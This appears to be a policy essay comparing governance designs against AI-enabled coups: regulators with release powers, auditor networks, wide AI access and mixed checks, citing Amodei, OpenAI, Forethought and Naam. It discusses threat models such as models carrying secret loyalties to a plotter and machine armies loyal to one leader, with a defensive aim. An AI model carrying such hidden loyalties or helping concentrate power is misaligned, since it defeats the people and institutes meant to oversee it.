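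Amodei would limit this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These limits would make it harder for a president to use the regulator against a lab he disliked. But they don't cover a leader who uses an obedient model to take power, unless tests for one of the four dangers reveal the plan. A regulator examining automated research might find a secret loyalty, but only if it looked for one. Even if the regulator blocked a release, the leader could still use the model inside the lab.

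OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a weaker body. The federal testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but could not approve or block them. If it missed its deadline, the lab could release the model anyway. Certified outside organisations would also assess large developers periodically, with early attention to the powerful models that labs use internally. These assessments could reveal an early-stage plot sooner, which Amodei's control over releases might not.

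A body that can only advise is also less dangerous if the wrong people control it. But OpenAI would leave the decision to release a model with the developer, who may be the person under suspicion. It would also have the federal law override state laws on the same risks, which would remove checks that a president does not control.

The main objection to a strong regulator is that someone might capture it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes a central unit to watch for dangers across the industry, suggests some defences against this. Officials would have to wait before moving between the unit and the companies. The unit could collect only the data it needed for a stated purpose, an oversight board would supervise it, and its powers would expire unless lawmakers renewed them. Expiry is useful because an abusive government would have to win a vote to keep the powers, whereas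 without it opponents would have to win a vote to remove them. The board helps only if the president cannot appoint all its members.

A single regulator is much less dangerous than a single developer. Some Americans have called for the government to merge frontier development into one national project. Forethought accepts that this could slow the race, allow more spending on safety and make models harder to steal. But no rival would have comparable skill to audit the project's models, and the government and army would depend on one supplier. Forethought therefore advises against centralising development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

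### The case for a network

Komaitis would spread expertise among many institutes instead. His best example is internet security. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, and the response was uncoordinated. The United States set up a response centre, but it never became a world authority. Networks, companies and governments formed their own teams, and in 1990 some of these teams created a forum called FIRST to share what they learned. A team close to a problem could act on it at once, and a warning from one team could protect the others.

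For frontier AI, a network of institutes would be most useful for detecting an attempt to seize power, because the network would be hard to capture. A president might silence an American institute, but not one in London or Nairobi. If the institutes used different tests, a lab's leaders would also have to deceive all of them.

Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. Many internet response teams looked after their own networks and could disconnect a machine, but an institute in Nairobi cannot switch off a data centre in Texas and may not even be able to inspect it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that distrust between major powers could make inspections of data centres and state research sites politically unacceptable. It also expects AI companies to become richer and more influential, and to lobby against restraint. A network that waits too long for legal powers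 may therefore find them harder to get.

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* accepts that no number of local institutions can undo the concentration of frontier development, but argues that they can still control how people use the models. A medical licensing body can refuse to certify practices built on tools it considers unsafe, an insurer can charge more for careless use, and a government buyer can reject a system. A lab must then satisfy many independent bodies instead of capturing one regulator.

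Those refusals could matter most in the third stage of a plot, before the government and army come to rely on a compromised model. If a thousand hospitals refused a model, the lab would lose money, but the few officials who buy systems for the armed forces make the decisions that matter for a coup. Professional bodies may also refuse for selfish reasons. One reader of the institute's essay objected that taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars might call them unsafe to protect their own jobs.

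### The case for spreading AI itself

Some people would give everyone the means to resist instead of relying on official bodies. Naam's *Two AI Futures to Choose From* contrasts a "Singleton" world, with one extremely powerful AI designed by trustworthy people, with a "Plural" world, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. He argues that plural societies have done the most for people's freedom and well-being, and that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He also says that fears of runaway AI rest largely on thought experiments, and that those who want a Singleton therefore need extremely strong evidence.

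In the strength test, the danger comes from one leader's advantage over the other centres. Distributing AI widely reduces that advantage by giving the other centres better models. A regulator with an equally capable model may also understand a warning faster.

One objection is that spreading AI could make some coups easier, because some AI abilities are weapons. A reader of Naam's essay asked him to imagine a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical arms. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that as hacking abilities spread to competitors and open models, a smaller group could disrupt a country at a critical moment.

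Suppose 10,000 groups have a model that could help them carry out a mass attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year. At least one would try in 63 percent of years. If defences stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, an attack would succeed in about 1 percent of years. The case for wide distribution therefore depends heavily on the quality of the defences, which may be much better against computer viruses than against biological ones.

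Access to a model is also different from access to the computers that run it. A lab that can run a million copies of a model still has a large advantage over a university that can run a thousand copies of the same one. Garrido-Merchán similarly argues that sharing an open model's weights does not give others the capacity to produce the next model. Naam's plural world would need many owners of large data centres as well as many users.

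Forethought would decide who gets access separately for each AI ability. Most people could have AI that is good at strategy, so that no politician had a monopoly on the best advice. Hacking tools would go first to those who defend critical systems, under supervision. Auditors and lab staff would share the AI that does AI research, because they need it to detect secret loyalties. Few people would have AI that designs weapons, and several public bodies would oversee its use. This gives up some of Naam's openness but keeps the part that matters most against a coup, which is that nobody has a dangerous ability alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reaches a compatible view, finding neither concentration nor wide access automatically safe, and examines who can contest decisions and who holds power in practice.

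### A strong regulator as one centre among several

These designs are compatible because they do different jobs. Wide access gives the other centres the skill to judge a lab, a network of auditors helps them detect a plot, and a regulator can act quickly on a warning. The regulator does not need the final say. It could be allowed to stop a lab for two weeks, but never to take over the lab's models, and only a court could extend the stop. If the regulator refused to act against a president's ally, a state attorney general could ask the same court to stop the lab.

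Amodei's proposals amount to a mixed design of this kind. He writes that AI may soon be too capable for either governments or companies to be fully trusted with it. Besides the regulator, he wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation, perhaps with an off switch held by judges or a legal review panel. He would ban the use of these weapons inside the United States. He would also give people facing government action a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. He thinks AI companies should divide power internally more than ordinary companies do.

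Several centres need not bring back the delay that supporters of a single regulator might worry about, as long as one centre can impose a short pause alone and the disagreement comes afterwards. A pause at the wrong time would delay a lab by two weeks, which is less than the 19 days Anthropic lost in the June withdrawal, when no court had to approve an extension.

A more serious objection is that the design depends on whoever controls armed force obeying the court. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a federal, polycentric system of checks among people, states, companies and AI systems, and acknowledges that it presupposes liberal-democratic institutions. In a country where one party controls the courts and the army, a regulator and an auditor answer to the same authority. Even in a democracy, no arrangement of civilian bodies can overpower an army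 that has replaced its soldiers with machines loyal to one person. Preventing such an army requires deciding in advance what the military buys, from how many suppliers, and how many human officers must agree before large numbers of weapons move.

In a mixed design, every checker still needs another to check it. Rosenbacke and colleagues write of their proposed supervisor that "There is no last checker, only the next one". But each checker needs only enough power to delay or expose the others, and a plotter has to defeat several of them before any of them raises the alarm.

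Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards before seizing power. It still expects them to reduce the risk substantially, partly because many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. An executive who has never had unsupervised access to the strongest model may never start planning to seize power. Nobody knows how many of the people who might seize power are opportunists like this. A determined leader could start by cutting the auditors' access or replacing a cautious director, and each step could still look like an ordinary business decision.
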